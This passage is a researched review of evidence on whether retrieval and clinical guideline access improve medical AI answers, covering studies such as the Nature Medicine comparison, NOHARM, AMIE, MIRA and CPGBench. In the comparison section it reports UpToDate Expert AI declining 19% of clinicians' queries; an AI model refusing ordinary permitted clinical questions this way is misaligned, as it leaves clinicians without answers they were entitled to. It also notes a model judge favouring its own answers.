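The p-value for GPT-4o's completeness was 0.0156, the lowest that the usual rank test for paired ratings can give with seven specialists, so all seven probably rated the version without the guideline as more complete. But each model wrote only one leaflet per version, and a second attempt might have turned out differently. The specialists' agreement about these leaflets therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o usually writes less complete ones with a guideline.

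Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble extracting information from a long, complex PDF. The task may also have contributed, because a patient leaflet needs broad, simple advice, and a model told to follow a guideline for clinicians may leave out useful things that the guideline doesn't discuss. The specialists rated the leaflets on general quality rather than against a reference answer from the guideline, so the grounded versions did not have their usual advantage.

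The other unfavourable result concerns lifestyle advice for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. *Evaluating the appropriateness and safety of generative AI in delivering lifestyle guidance* (Makino, She and colleagues, 2025) compared plain GPT-4o with two source-linked systems and a heart-rhythm specialist. One system searched question-and-answer pairs based on a scientific statement, and the other searched summaries of research papers. Five other specialists rated each source of advice a total of 100 times. They judged GPT-4o's answers consistent with scientific consensus in 88 ratings, compared with 67 and 62 for the source-linked systems and 80 for the specialist.

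The source-linked systems scored lower than GPT-4o, but they ran on GPT-4, an older model. They also wrote in English, and a translation program turned their answers into Japanese, while GPT-4o answered in Japanese directly. Either difference could have lowered their scores. The test does show that an older model with sources can give worse advice than a newer model without them.

### When retrieval makes answers worse

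Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence on how retrieval does harm. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on 100 real patient questions and 100 exam-style cases. Without retrieval, 68.0% of GPT-4o's answers were free of factual errors. With 16 retrieved passages per question, that share was 6 percentage points lower. Llama's share started much lower and fell by only 1 point, but its answers became less complete.

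For each question, the experts had a list of essential facts that a good answer should contain. They checked whether the search had found each fact, whether the model had cited the passage containing it, and whether the answer included it. The table shows the percentage of essential facts that the answers included without and with retrieval.

| What happened to the fact during retrieval | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
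|---|---|---|
| The search found it and the model cited the passage | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| The search found it but the model did not cite the passage | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| The search did not find it | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Retrieval helped only when the search found a fact and the model used it. When the search missed a fact, Llama often left out something it would have included without retrieval, apparently because the retrieved passages shifted its answer towards other subjects. The search found only about a third of the essential facts, so the losses outweighed the gains.

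Irrelevant passages may also introduce errors. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%, so the stronger model seems better at ignoring irrelevant passages. Unusual questions may explain part of the difference, because the search is more likely to fail on them and the model is more likely to get them wrong whatever passage it cites.

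Even a system that searches one well-chosen guideline can run into this problem. If a user asks something the guideline doesn't cover, none of the passages will contain the answer. The thrombosis question in the brain-injury study is an example. Tests with questions written from the guideline leave out such questions, so they probably overstate the benefit of guideline access in everyday use.

Even relevant guideline text can lead a model to give flawed answers. Masanneck and colleagues describe answers that merged contradictory recommendations from different sources or repeated an outdated dose threshold. In another case, the system found the right guideline but didn't mention that the recommended treatment was off-label (not approved by regulators for that use). One answer only endorsed the retrieved guideline, without giving the details the user had asked for.

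Retrieval also helps little when the model can already answer correctly without it. GPT-4o scored 92.2% without retrieval on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Ordinary retrieval lowered its score whether Kim and colleagues supplied one passage or 32.

Filtering the passages and rewriting the search query prevented much of the damage, although neither step helped consistently on its own. Together they raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points over its score without retrieval, but they did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy on the three exam sets where it already scored above 86%.

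## Do medical AI products built on retrieval beat the newest general models?

Retrieval adds little when a model can already answer correctly without it, so medical products built on retrieval might have little advantage over the newest general models. The tests from 2026 conflict. In a June study in Nature Medicine, three general models outperformed two widely used medical products. Within weeks, medical products outperformed general models in two other evaluations. Differences in where the questions came from and how researchers accessed the products probably explain part of the disagreement. None of the tests shows how much retrieval itself contributed.

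AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that the two products in the Nature Medicine study were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which draw only on clinical sources. OpenEvidence is free for verified US clinicians and shows ads, while UpToDate's tool costs an individual about $699 a year. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French summary of a JAMA study, reports that more than 950,000 US clinicians asked OpenEvidence 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Three of the JAMA study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

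### The Nature Medicine study

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at NYU Langone Health in New York, first released their comparison as a preprint. Nature Medicine then published a much expanded version as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The journal also published the *Peer Review File*, with the reviewers' objections and the researchers' replies.

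The final version compares the two products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all with web search on. The three tests were 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 items from HealthBench, and 100 real queries from clinicians. The general models did better on all three.

The MedQA and HealthBench results are weak evidence, partly because of their timing. The researchers collected OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025 and UpToDate's in November 2025. During the revision they switched to newer general models, which they tested in February 2026, but kept the products' old answers. The general models therefore had three to five extra months of development.

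In February 2026, the researchers tested every system on real questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's secure version of GPT during their work. Three of twelve US physicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. The researchers included Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, as a baseline.

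Physicians could add a note to a low score, and the researchers later sorted these notes by type of error. The table shows the average scores and two of the error types.

| System | Average score (1–4) | Notes on missing safety-critical information | Notes on disorganised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 4 | 3 |
| Google AI Overviews | 3.27 | 8 | 0 |
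| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 3 | 1 |

The general models scored statistically significantly higher than the medical products, and Google's free summaries did about as well as the products. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the products, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.10 to 0.20. The scores are therefore informative only when averaged.

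The physicians also flagged harmful content and hallucinations, and neither differed significantly between the systems (p = 0.55 and p = 0.42). The systems may still differ in safety, because hallucinations seem to have been rare (only four of the notes mention one) and a test on 100 queries can detect only large differences in rare events.

UpToDate's low average may be mostly due to refusals. It declined to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1–3% for OpenEvidence and the general models. By this reference's own calculation, UpToDate's remaining answers averaged about 3.68 if every refusal received the lowest mark of 1, roughly level with the general models, and about 3.44 if refusals averaged 2, which is still below them. It is fair to count refusals against a product because they don't help the clinician, but they are a different fault from bad advice.

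OpenEvidence scored lowest of all on clarity (2.84), and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The notes only partly support this. Physicians complained about disorganised answers from OpenEvidence more than from any other system, but also complained most often about missing safety-critical information.

### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer thought the first version's flaws were too deep for an ordinary revision to fix. OpenAI had created HealthBench, its GPT-4.1 had done all the grading, and its GPT-5 was among the top systems. No physician had rated any answers. In response, the researchers added the real queries and replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but these were the same models being tested. The reviewer still objected, and the researchers agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the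 main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

Both reviewers worried that the general models had seen the test questions in training, since MedQA and HealthBench are public. The researchers replied that the NYU queries had never been public and produced the same ranking. This answers the objection well, but the queries are biased in another way. They came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT tool, and clinicians may ask a medical reference product other kinds of question. The choice of queries did not favour GPT in particular, though, since Gemini scored higher.

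The researchers had sent questions to the general models through programming interfaces, but had queried the products by hand in a web browser because, they said, the products had no public programming interface. When the reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, the researchers declined because layout and wordiness are part of what a clinician experiences when using a product. This is reasonable as long as the physicians rated what a user would see on screen, but copying an answer out of a browser can damage its formatting.

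The reviewer also noted that the study did not compare cost, speed or citation quality. The researchers added a table of prices and listed the other two as limitations. Citation quality matters because citations are a main selling point of these products. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,979 of OpenEvidence's citations and confirmed none as fabricated. It did not test whether the cited papers support OpenEvidence's claims.

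### The companies' response

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology, Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. It alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its programming interface to build a competing product at their hospital, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal requires. The allegation is a good reason for another team to replicate the study, but it doesn't explain why 12 blinded physicians preferred the general models.

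UpToDate objected that the study had a small sample and no rigorous clinical reference standard, and that others could not reproduce it. The complaint about reproducibility is fair, because the researchers published their scoring rubric but only some of the questions.

OpenEvidence also argued that general models had already seen common benchmark questions, a criticism Kucharski discusses in *Benchmark bickering*. Three months later, the company announced that its Darwin model had earned the first perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). If MedQA is too contaminated to rank general models, Darwin's perfect score is also weak evidence for OpenEvidence.

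### The same contest on OpenEvidence's questions

A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, again with web search on, using 620 questions that physicians asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. For each question, a physician from the relevant specialty saw two answers without the systems' names. On each of five criteria, the physician chose the better answer or called them about equal. 149 physicians took part.

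The main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. The table shows this difference for accuracy, in percentage points.

| Comparison | OpenEvidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, citations hidden | +24.7 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −21.1 |
| Citations shown | +35.7 | −11.2 | −9.3 | −15.3 |
| Only physicians without an OpenEvidence account | +22.6 | −3.6 | −4.6 | −16.2 |
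| HealthBench questions instead | +14.1 | −9.1 | −2.9 | −8.0 |

Physicians rated OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%. In the remaining comparisons, about 40%, they found no clear difference.

OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, emailed the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the authors is affiliated with the company. Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and the team published the questions, answers and ratings. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians contacted finished the survey, and those who did may not be typical. OpenEvidence kept most of its lead among physicians without an account, which suggests that loyal users did not produce the result.

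The choice of questions is a bigger concern. Each study drew its real queries from users of one side's product, and that side won. Adam Rodman, a physician who researches medical AI, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and takes difficult cases to a general model. If many clinicians do the same, OpenEvidence's logs contain mostly questions it handles well, and a hospital's GPT logs contain a different mix.

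The 187 HealthBench questions are a partial check, because they came from neither product's users. OpenEvidence still led on them, by a smaller margin, whereas the general models won on HealthBench in the Nature Medicine study. The type of judge probably does not explain the reversal. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the answers to the real queries, the models also generally picked OpenEvidence as the best, even though GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. A more likely explanation is that the OpenEvidence answers in the Nature Medicine study were about nine months older. The scoring method also differed, with fixed criteria in one study and direct comparisons in the other.

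How researchers access a product may also matter. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's programming interface to avoid the formatting and truncation errors that copying answers from its website can cause. Such errors could explain some of the complaints about disorganised answers in the Nature Medicine study, though nobody has tested this.

Answer length explains only part of the result. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which probably lowered its scores. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as those of Claude and Gemini, and its win difference for accuracy was positive (+17.2) even when its answer was the shorter one.

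OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis was for source quality (+38.8 points), but this figure is hard to interpret because the physicians could not see the citations. They may have judged by the studies and guidelines named in the text, or they may have rated the better-looking answer highly on everything. When citations were visible, the lead grew to 59.3 points. This result is more relevant to how clinicians use the product, but the citation style may have revealed which system wrote the answer.

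### NOHARM: questions from neither side

The strongest evidence for medical products comes from the NOHARM safety benchmark (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025, *First, do NOHARM*). Its 100 cases are based on real written consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. Twenty-nine physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how appropriate they were and how much harm a mistake would do. A system can fail by recommending a harmful action or omitting one the patient needs.

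In the first version, from December 2025, a retrieval product led narrowly. ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* lists LiSA, from the company AMBOSS, at 62.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.9%. LiSA also had the most complete answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on avoiding harm.

Wu and colleagues revised the benchmark in July 2026 and tested newer systems. In this version, four clinical retrieval systems outperformed the best general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as the best open-weight model. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that LiSA scored 86.15% on the main measure. Its potential for severe harm was 2.9% of cases, compared with 37% for a control that always recommended doing nothing.

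Other companies publicized favorable results from the same study. Mullie (2026) announced in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* that Doximity's product had beaten OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. OpenEvidence issued a press release about how often physicians in the study chose to use its product.

The main score combines precision and recall, with each action weighted by the harm at stake: 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Suppose a patient needs seven actions, of which one could cause severe harm if omitted, two moderate harm and four mild harm. The weights add up to 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. An answer with just the most important action and one of the moderate ones has a recall of 32/44, or 73%. An answer with the other six actions but not the most important one has a recall of 20/44, or 45%.

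NOHARM is more convincing than the other two tests because its questions did not come from either side's users. Wu and colleagues also kept 70% of the cases private. To see what cheating would look like, they built two systems with access to the public cases. These scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated systems showed that pattern.

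Some features of the design could even have favoured the general models. Eight of them suggested the possible actions that the physicians rated, and Google's Gemini models did the grading. The grader agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with each other (kappa 0.78).

The NOHARM benchmark rewards thorough answers. The grader often counts an action as missing if the answer only implies it, and many of the omissions were advice to the patient or follow-up plans that a specialist might leave to the referring doctor. When Wu and colleagues tested a penalty for long answers, the ranking hardly changed. Still, a system that scores well may not be the best choice for someone who wants a brief answer about a drug dose.

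### A newer test with a mixed result

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* shows how much the ranking can depend on the type of case. This November 2026 benchmark compares eight general models with OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4, a system developed for medicine. OpenEvidence scored highest on real-world scenarios (0.447), well ahead of third-placed Kimi-K3 (0.345).

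On standardised scenarios, Baichuan-M4 came first, and OpenEvidence (0.363) was behind at least three general models, including Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro (0.453) and Qwen3.8-Max (0.448). Those two came seventh and ninth on the real-world scenarios. A buyer who relied on the standardised scenarios would therefore have reached nearly the opposite conclusion from one who relied on the real-world scenarios.

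### Why the effect of grounding remains unknown

None of these studies can isolate the effect of grounding, because the products differ from the general models in too many ways. The makers of OpenEvidence and UpToDate do not disclose how their systems work, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a product's score comes from its underlying model.

In both the Nature Medicine study and the study by Feng and colleagues, the general models could also search the web, where many guidelines are freely available. Those studies therefore compared one kind of retrieval with another. If OpenEvidence wins, its collection of sources may be better than the open web, but the result does not measure the benefit of having sources.

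The medical products and general models also differ in their instructions. Wu and colleagues ran their cases both without special instructions and with a prompt that asked for a complete plan in either 200 or 500 words. The general models did best with the prompt, while many of the medical systems did better without it, probably because their makers had already built in suitable instructions. Some of the products' advantage may therefore come from a well-written prompt, which a hospital could add to a general model at little cost. Feng and colleagues gave the general models little prompting and say their results compare the systems as a clinician would find them, not what the underlying models could achieve.

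Companies also refine their products in ways unrelated to search. According to Mullie, practising physicians at Doximity review and edit answers, and the company uses their edits to improve later answers.

To separate these effects, a company would have to run its product with medical search, with ordinary web search, and with no search, while keeping the model and instructions the same. Outside researchers can do this with a system they build themselves, as in the within-model tests on the oral cancer guideline, but not with a closed product. Researchers would also have to work quickly, because OpenEvidence released three new production models in September 2026 and the results from June and July already describe an older version.

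## Does grounding help with diagnosis, and with patients the guideline does not describe?

There is little direct evidence that guideline access improves diagnosis. Most of the tests so far began with a question that a known guideline answers, whereas a doctor seeing a new patient begins with symptoms, and the patient may have several illnesses at once. Two medical agents described in Nature in 2026 matched or outperformed physicians in simulations, but one of them had no guidelines to search. For the other, the choice of language model seems to have mattered more than the guideline search. A grounded system can also cite a guideline accurately and still give bad advice because the guideline does not fit the patient.

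### Finding the right guideline

Treatment guidelines are organised by disease, so a system has to work out what the patient probably has before it can search for the right guideline. It must ask about symptoms, request an examination and tests, and list the diseases that could explain the results. This is harder than answering a question that names the disease, which may partly explain why the grounded GPT-4o did worse on patient cases than on knowledge questions in the neurology test.

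Suppose a man arrives with sudden chest pain, shortness of breath and heavy sweating. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeartAgent* that these symptoms fit a heart attack, a clot in the lungs or an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). These conditions need different treatment. Suppose the model diagnoses a heart attack and the search returns the heart attack guideline. The answer then recommends aspirin and an anticoagulant, with the correct recommendation numbers and grades.

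If the man has an aortic dissection, these drugs could make the bleeding worse. Every citation is accurate, so software that checks citations against the search log would find nothing wrong. The error happened before the search, when the system did not ask whether the pain spread to the back or compare the blood pressure in both arms, so a better search of the heart attack guideline would not have helped.

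One remedy is to search for guidelines on every plausible diagnosis, especially the dangerous ones. Another is to treat the first diagnosis as provisional and look for findings that contradict it. Tests of these systems can hide the problem if they supply the diagnosis. For example, in Vaid and colleagues' simulated hospital, the software released guideline text only after the agent named the correct disease.

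### Early results on hospital records

In 2024, the open models available to researchers were poor at this task. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to a Boston hospital with acute abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The models received the patient's history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan. They had no guidelines to search, and the researchers used guidelines only to judge the models' decisions.

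The study, often cited as showing that language models diagnose worse than doctors, compared the two on only 80 of its patients. Both sides received all the test results at the start. The four hospital doctors averaged roughly 88% to 93%, depending on their seniority, and the models scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower. No doctor did the harder version, in which the models had to request the information themselves. The three models able to attempt it scored between 46% and 55%, compared with between 59% and 68% when they were given all the results.

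The models also departed from guidelines. One requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients, although all the guidelines recommend one. Another often failed to order pancreatic enzyme tests for patients with pancreatitis. The models rarely recommended removing part of the bowel when diverticulitis had perforated it. Hager and colleagues scored treatment only for patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly, so a wrong diagnosis does not explain these omissions. A guideline might have prevented some of them.

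But more text may also have made these models worse. They usually diagnosed best when they received the history and only one type of test result. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points when it received the laboratory results without the examination and scans. Llama 2 and its derivatives are now several generations old, so the study provides little evidence about current models. Data agreements prevented Hager and colleagues from testing GPT-4.

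### MIRA: following guidelines without a guideline search

MIRA, the agent in *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, did much better on records from the same hospital. It runs on GPT-4o, with OpenAI's o1-preview for planning. It questions a simulated patient and uses 11 tools to order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and admit patients. The cases cover eight conditions, including the four that Hager and colleagues used.

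| | Correct diagnoses in the same 311 cases |
|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% |
| Four board-certified physicians | 78.1% |
| Six physicians of mixed seniority | 71.1% |

MIRA also followed prescribing guidelines more often than the board-certified physicians (by 35 percentage points) and the mixed group (by 36). For example, it was more likely to order intravenous fluids for pancreatitis. Some of this gap may exist because physicians did not bother to enter routine orders in a simulation, as with the "continue home meds" shorthand.

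MIRA achieved this without retrieving any guidelines. It used retrieval only to look up procedure codes, and the researchers used the guidelines for scoring. The result shows that a general model can follow common emergency guidelines using what it learned in training, at least for well-known conditions. Retrieving guidelines might still help. MIRA's antibiotic choices fully matched the guidelines only for pneumonia, and the researchers suggest that retrieval could improve the match, though they did not test this.

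### Retrieval in heart diagnosis

HeartAgent comes closer to a test of retrieval for diagnosis. One model proposes heart conditions, another suggests diseases from other specialties, and a third reviews the list. The system can search cardiology references as it works, and at the end it looks for sources to support its reasons. Zhou and colleagues ran the same base models with and without this system. On 30 published cases, it raised agreement with the experts' three most likely diagnoses by a relative 22.7% on average across GPT-5 and three other commercial models.

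This improvement cannot be credited to the references alone, because the system also added reviewers and several rounds of checking. Sources cannot settle a diagnosis by themselves. In one of the printed cases, the patient was losing large amounts of protein in her urine. The system listed this as evidence for both amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the organs, and diabetic kidney disease, citing a textbook passage for each. Both were reasonable possibilities, but the passages did not show which was more likely.

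### AMIE: searching whole guidelines

AMIE, a research system from Google, does use guidelines. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with two parts. One talks to the patient by text chat, and the other plans tests and treatment using 627 documents from NICE and BMJ Best Practice, a British clinical reference.

The planning part writes up to five search queries, compares them with document summaries, and adds about six complete documents, rather than short passages, to the model's input. While the search runs, the model drafts four plans from what it learned in training. It then uses the retrieved text to merge the drafts into one plan, with citations for individual items.

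Searching for several topics gives some protection against a wrong first guess. In an example from *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, an invented patient has headaches caused by an undiagnosed pheochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour that raises blood pressure. AMIE's plan cites guidance on both ordinary high blood pressure and the tumour, and includes tests that could tell them apart. A reviewer noticed that the plan does not mention genetic testing, and the published version acknowledges the omission.

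Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Trained actors played the patients, and the physicians could consult the same documents as AMIE. Specialists rated the consultations without knowing who had conducted them. They rated AMIE's overall management reasoning as no worse than the physicians', its tests and treatments as more precise, and its plans as closer to the guidelines. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that the specialists judged 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians'.

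The physicians may have performed worse than they usually do. They worked by text chat and could not search 627 documents as fast as software. They practised in India and Canada, and one reviewer asked whether they would have scored better if judged against their local guidelines. Another reviewer read the conversations Google released and found one physician's behaviour highly questionable. In another conversation, about rheumatoid arthritis, the physician jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions.

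### What happens when AMIE loses its guidelines

The main comparison with physicians cannot show how much the guidelines contributed, because AMIE always had them. In a separate multiple-choice test of drug knowledge, both AMIE and the physicians did better with reference material than without it. But the questions came from those same drug references, so this test also measured lookup.

Two experiments in the supplement to the 2026 Nature version of *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* are more relevant. In the first, the researchers varied how much guideline text AMIE received for 20 practice cases, and its plans improved with retrieval. Gemini 1.5 Pro, another Google model, judged the plans. Under every method, it chose AMIE's plans over the reference plans 75% to 95% of the time, so it seems biased towards machine-written plans in general. AMIE's planning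 component also received written case descriptions, so it did not have to obtain the facts from a patient.

The second experiment removed the entire planning part, including its guidelines, and repeated the 100 cases with a simulated patient. The table shows the share of visits for which an automated judge rated the management plan appropriate. "Stepwise" means the chat part planned, drafted and revised each reply.

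| Model | Simple chat, without → with planning part | Stepwise chat, without → with planning part |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.7% → 80.3% | 82.0% → 79.0% |
| AMIE's trained version of Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69.7% → 78.7% | 75.7% → 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% → 94.7% | 94.7% → 93.7% |

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The only clear improvement is for AMIE's trained model with simple chat. In the configuration that was compared with the physicians (trained model, stepwise chat), the planning part did not improve the rating. Switching to Gemini 2.5 Flash made a much larger difference.

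The Decoder concludes that the specialised design greatly helped the older model but hardly helped the newer one. It is doubtful that the design made even the older model's plans more appropriate, although the planning part improved some other ratings.

This experiment could have missed a benefit of the guidelines. The researchers left out the rating criteria about guideline use because the judge was not set up to consult the documents, so a plan that followed a recent recommendation may not have scored any higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the judge and the simulated patient, which may have inflated its own scores. To isolate the effect of the guidelines, the researchers would have to keep the planning part, remove only the documents, and have blinded specialists rate the plans.

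Other work, such as *ResidencyRL* (2026), has improved the model itself. It trained Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated clinics using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results. The model's average score on 120 of AMIE's multi-visit cases rose from about 85% to 89%. This comparison measures the effect of training, not of guidelines.

### Prostate screening with a rule built in

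The prostate-screening system that scored 95.5% estimates the patient's life expectancy from age and other illnesses before retrieving any guideline text, according to *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models in Guideline-Concordant Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing* (2025). It rules out screening for anyone unlikely to live another ten years. For the rest, it searches a European and an American guideline on the PSA test, a blood test used to look for prostate cancer.

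The researchers wrote 44 fictional cases and ran the system five times on each. It got the same two cases wrong every time, so the published score of 210 out of 220 amounts to 42 out of 44. The 95% confidence interval, calculated for this report, is about 85% to 99%.

In one of the two mistakes, the life-expectancy rule excluded a 72-year-old man despite his strong risk factors for prostate cancer. In the other, the system retrieved the relevant European text, which gave 3.0 as the usual PSA threshold, but the model misapplied it, calling a 55-year-old's PSA of 2.8 "moderately elevated" and recommending another test.

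The five junior clinicians did better with documents than from memory, but they averaged only 28 seconds per case with documents and 23 from memory. The two guidelines have 239 and 47 pages, so five extra seconds left little time to read them. The comparison may be realistic for a busy clinic, but it does not show how well a junior doctor could do after reading the relevant section. The researchers also did not test the same model without guidelines, so the study cannot show what retrieval contributed.

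### Recognising a recommendation and following it

A model may have learned a recommendation in training but not use it when it applies. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, measured this with a test set called CPGBench. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and had a language model write a conversation based on each one.

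They used each conversation in two ways. In the detection task, the model saw the whole conversation and had to identify the recommendation in it and name the guideline. In the adherence task, the conversation stopped just before the clinician applied the recommendation, and the model had to write the next reply. An automated judge then checked whether the reply agreed with the recommendation. Eight models answered without retrieval, four of which appear here:

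| Model | Identified the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Part of the gap between identifying and following a recommendation comes from the design, because spotting advice in a conversation is easier than producing it. A model could also reply sensibly, for example by first asking another question, without giving the one recommendation the judge was checking for. But the judge was sometimes too lenient. In one case it accepted a general mention of immunotherapy when the guideline recommended a specific drug.

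The gap was wider for 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause death or severe harm within days. GPT-5 identified 86.9% of these but followed only 61.3%. Retrieval would make it much easier to name the source, because the software can store each guideline's title with its text. It is less certain to raise adherence, because the system would have to detect during a conversation that a recommendation applies and then search for it. Tan and colleagues did not test this.

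### When the guideline does not fit

Sometimes the guideline contains no answer, as with the question about blood clots in the brain-injury study. A system can then search other documents, answer from training or decline. Answering from training is often reasonable if the user can see that the system has done so. In AMIE's plan for the patient with headaches, 4 of the 14 items have no reference, including the advice to take paracetamol, so a doctor can see which items to check elsewhere.

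An outdated guideline is harder to detect because the system still finds an answer and cites it correctly. Most old recommendations remain valid, so a test that samples from the whole document will mostly miss the problem. Tan and colleagues found, for instance, that GPT-4o could follow advice on flu vaccination from a guideline newer than the model, because an earlier version contained the same advice. A useful test focuses on recommendations that have changed, as the test by Siepmann and colleagues did for hepatitis B.

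Zeng and colleagues found that models often leave out part of a revision, so supplying the new evidence is not enough. A hospital can prevent some errors with ordinary document management, by removing old versions from the search, showing the publication date with each answer, and setting a date to check for revisions.

Current guidelines can also disagree with each other. The prostate system generated a separate answer from each guideline and then combined them. When the European and American guidelines recommended different testing intervals, it presented both. This is better than giving an interval that neither recommends, but someone still has to choose when to test the patient. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with either guideline, which may have favoured the system, since the clinicians usually relied on only one.

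The right clinical choice often depends on the country, because drugs, tests and screening programmes differ. In CPGBench, most models correctly identified guidelines from the UK, the US and the World Health Organization more often than those from elsewhere. GPT-5 outperformed the DeepSeek and Qwen models in most regions but not on guidelines from mainland China. Having a collection of local documents is therefore a good reason to use retrieval, provided that the system gives local guidance priority when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

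Patients with several illnesses are a more difficult problem. A guideline on blood clots may recommend an anticoagulant, while one on brain injury may warn that bleeding is more dangerous after a recent injury. Both can be correct, and retrieving them does not determine which risk is greater for this patient. AMIE can at least consider several complete guidelines together. Half of its 100 test cases were made harder by another illness, inconsistent information from the patient, or both.

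The tests on hospital records are weaker here. Hager and colleagues excluded patients who had more than one of the four conditions. A reviewer of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* objected that its cases were each built around a single diagnosis and so left out patients with multiple illnesses or vague symptoms, who are common in emergency departments. High scores on these cases do not establish that an agent can handle such patients.

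### When a system should decline to answer

Declining to answer, or abstention, prevents some errors but also withholds some correct answers. Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions. One answers all of them, and the other declines 20. The numbers here are invented:

| | Answers everything | Declines 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 | 76 |
| Wrong | 15 | 4 |
| Correct, out of all questions | 85% | 76% |
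| Correct, out of questions answered | 85% | 95% |
| Score if each error costs 1 point | 70 | 72 |
| Score if each error costs 3 points | 40 | 64 |

The second system avoids 11 errors by declining to answer, but it also loses 9 correct answers. This lowers its ordinary accuracy, a measure that rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe. Accuracy on answered questions alone can reward declining too often, because a system could score 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest. A study should report both accuracy figures and the share of questions declined.

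A penalty for errors also determines how confident a system should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns nothing, answering pays off only when the probability of being correct is above:

c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always raises the expected score. With a penalty of 1 point, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, when it is more than 75% likely. The penalty should depend on the potential harm, so it should be higher for a drug dose than for the title of a guideline.

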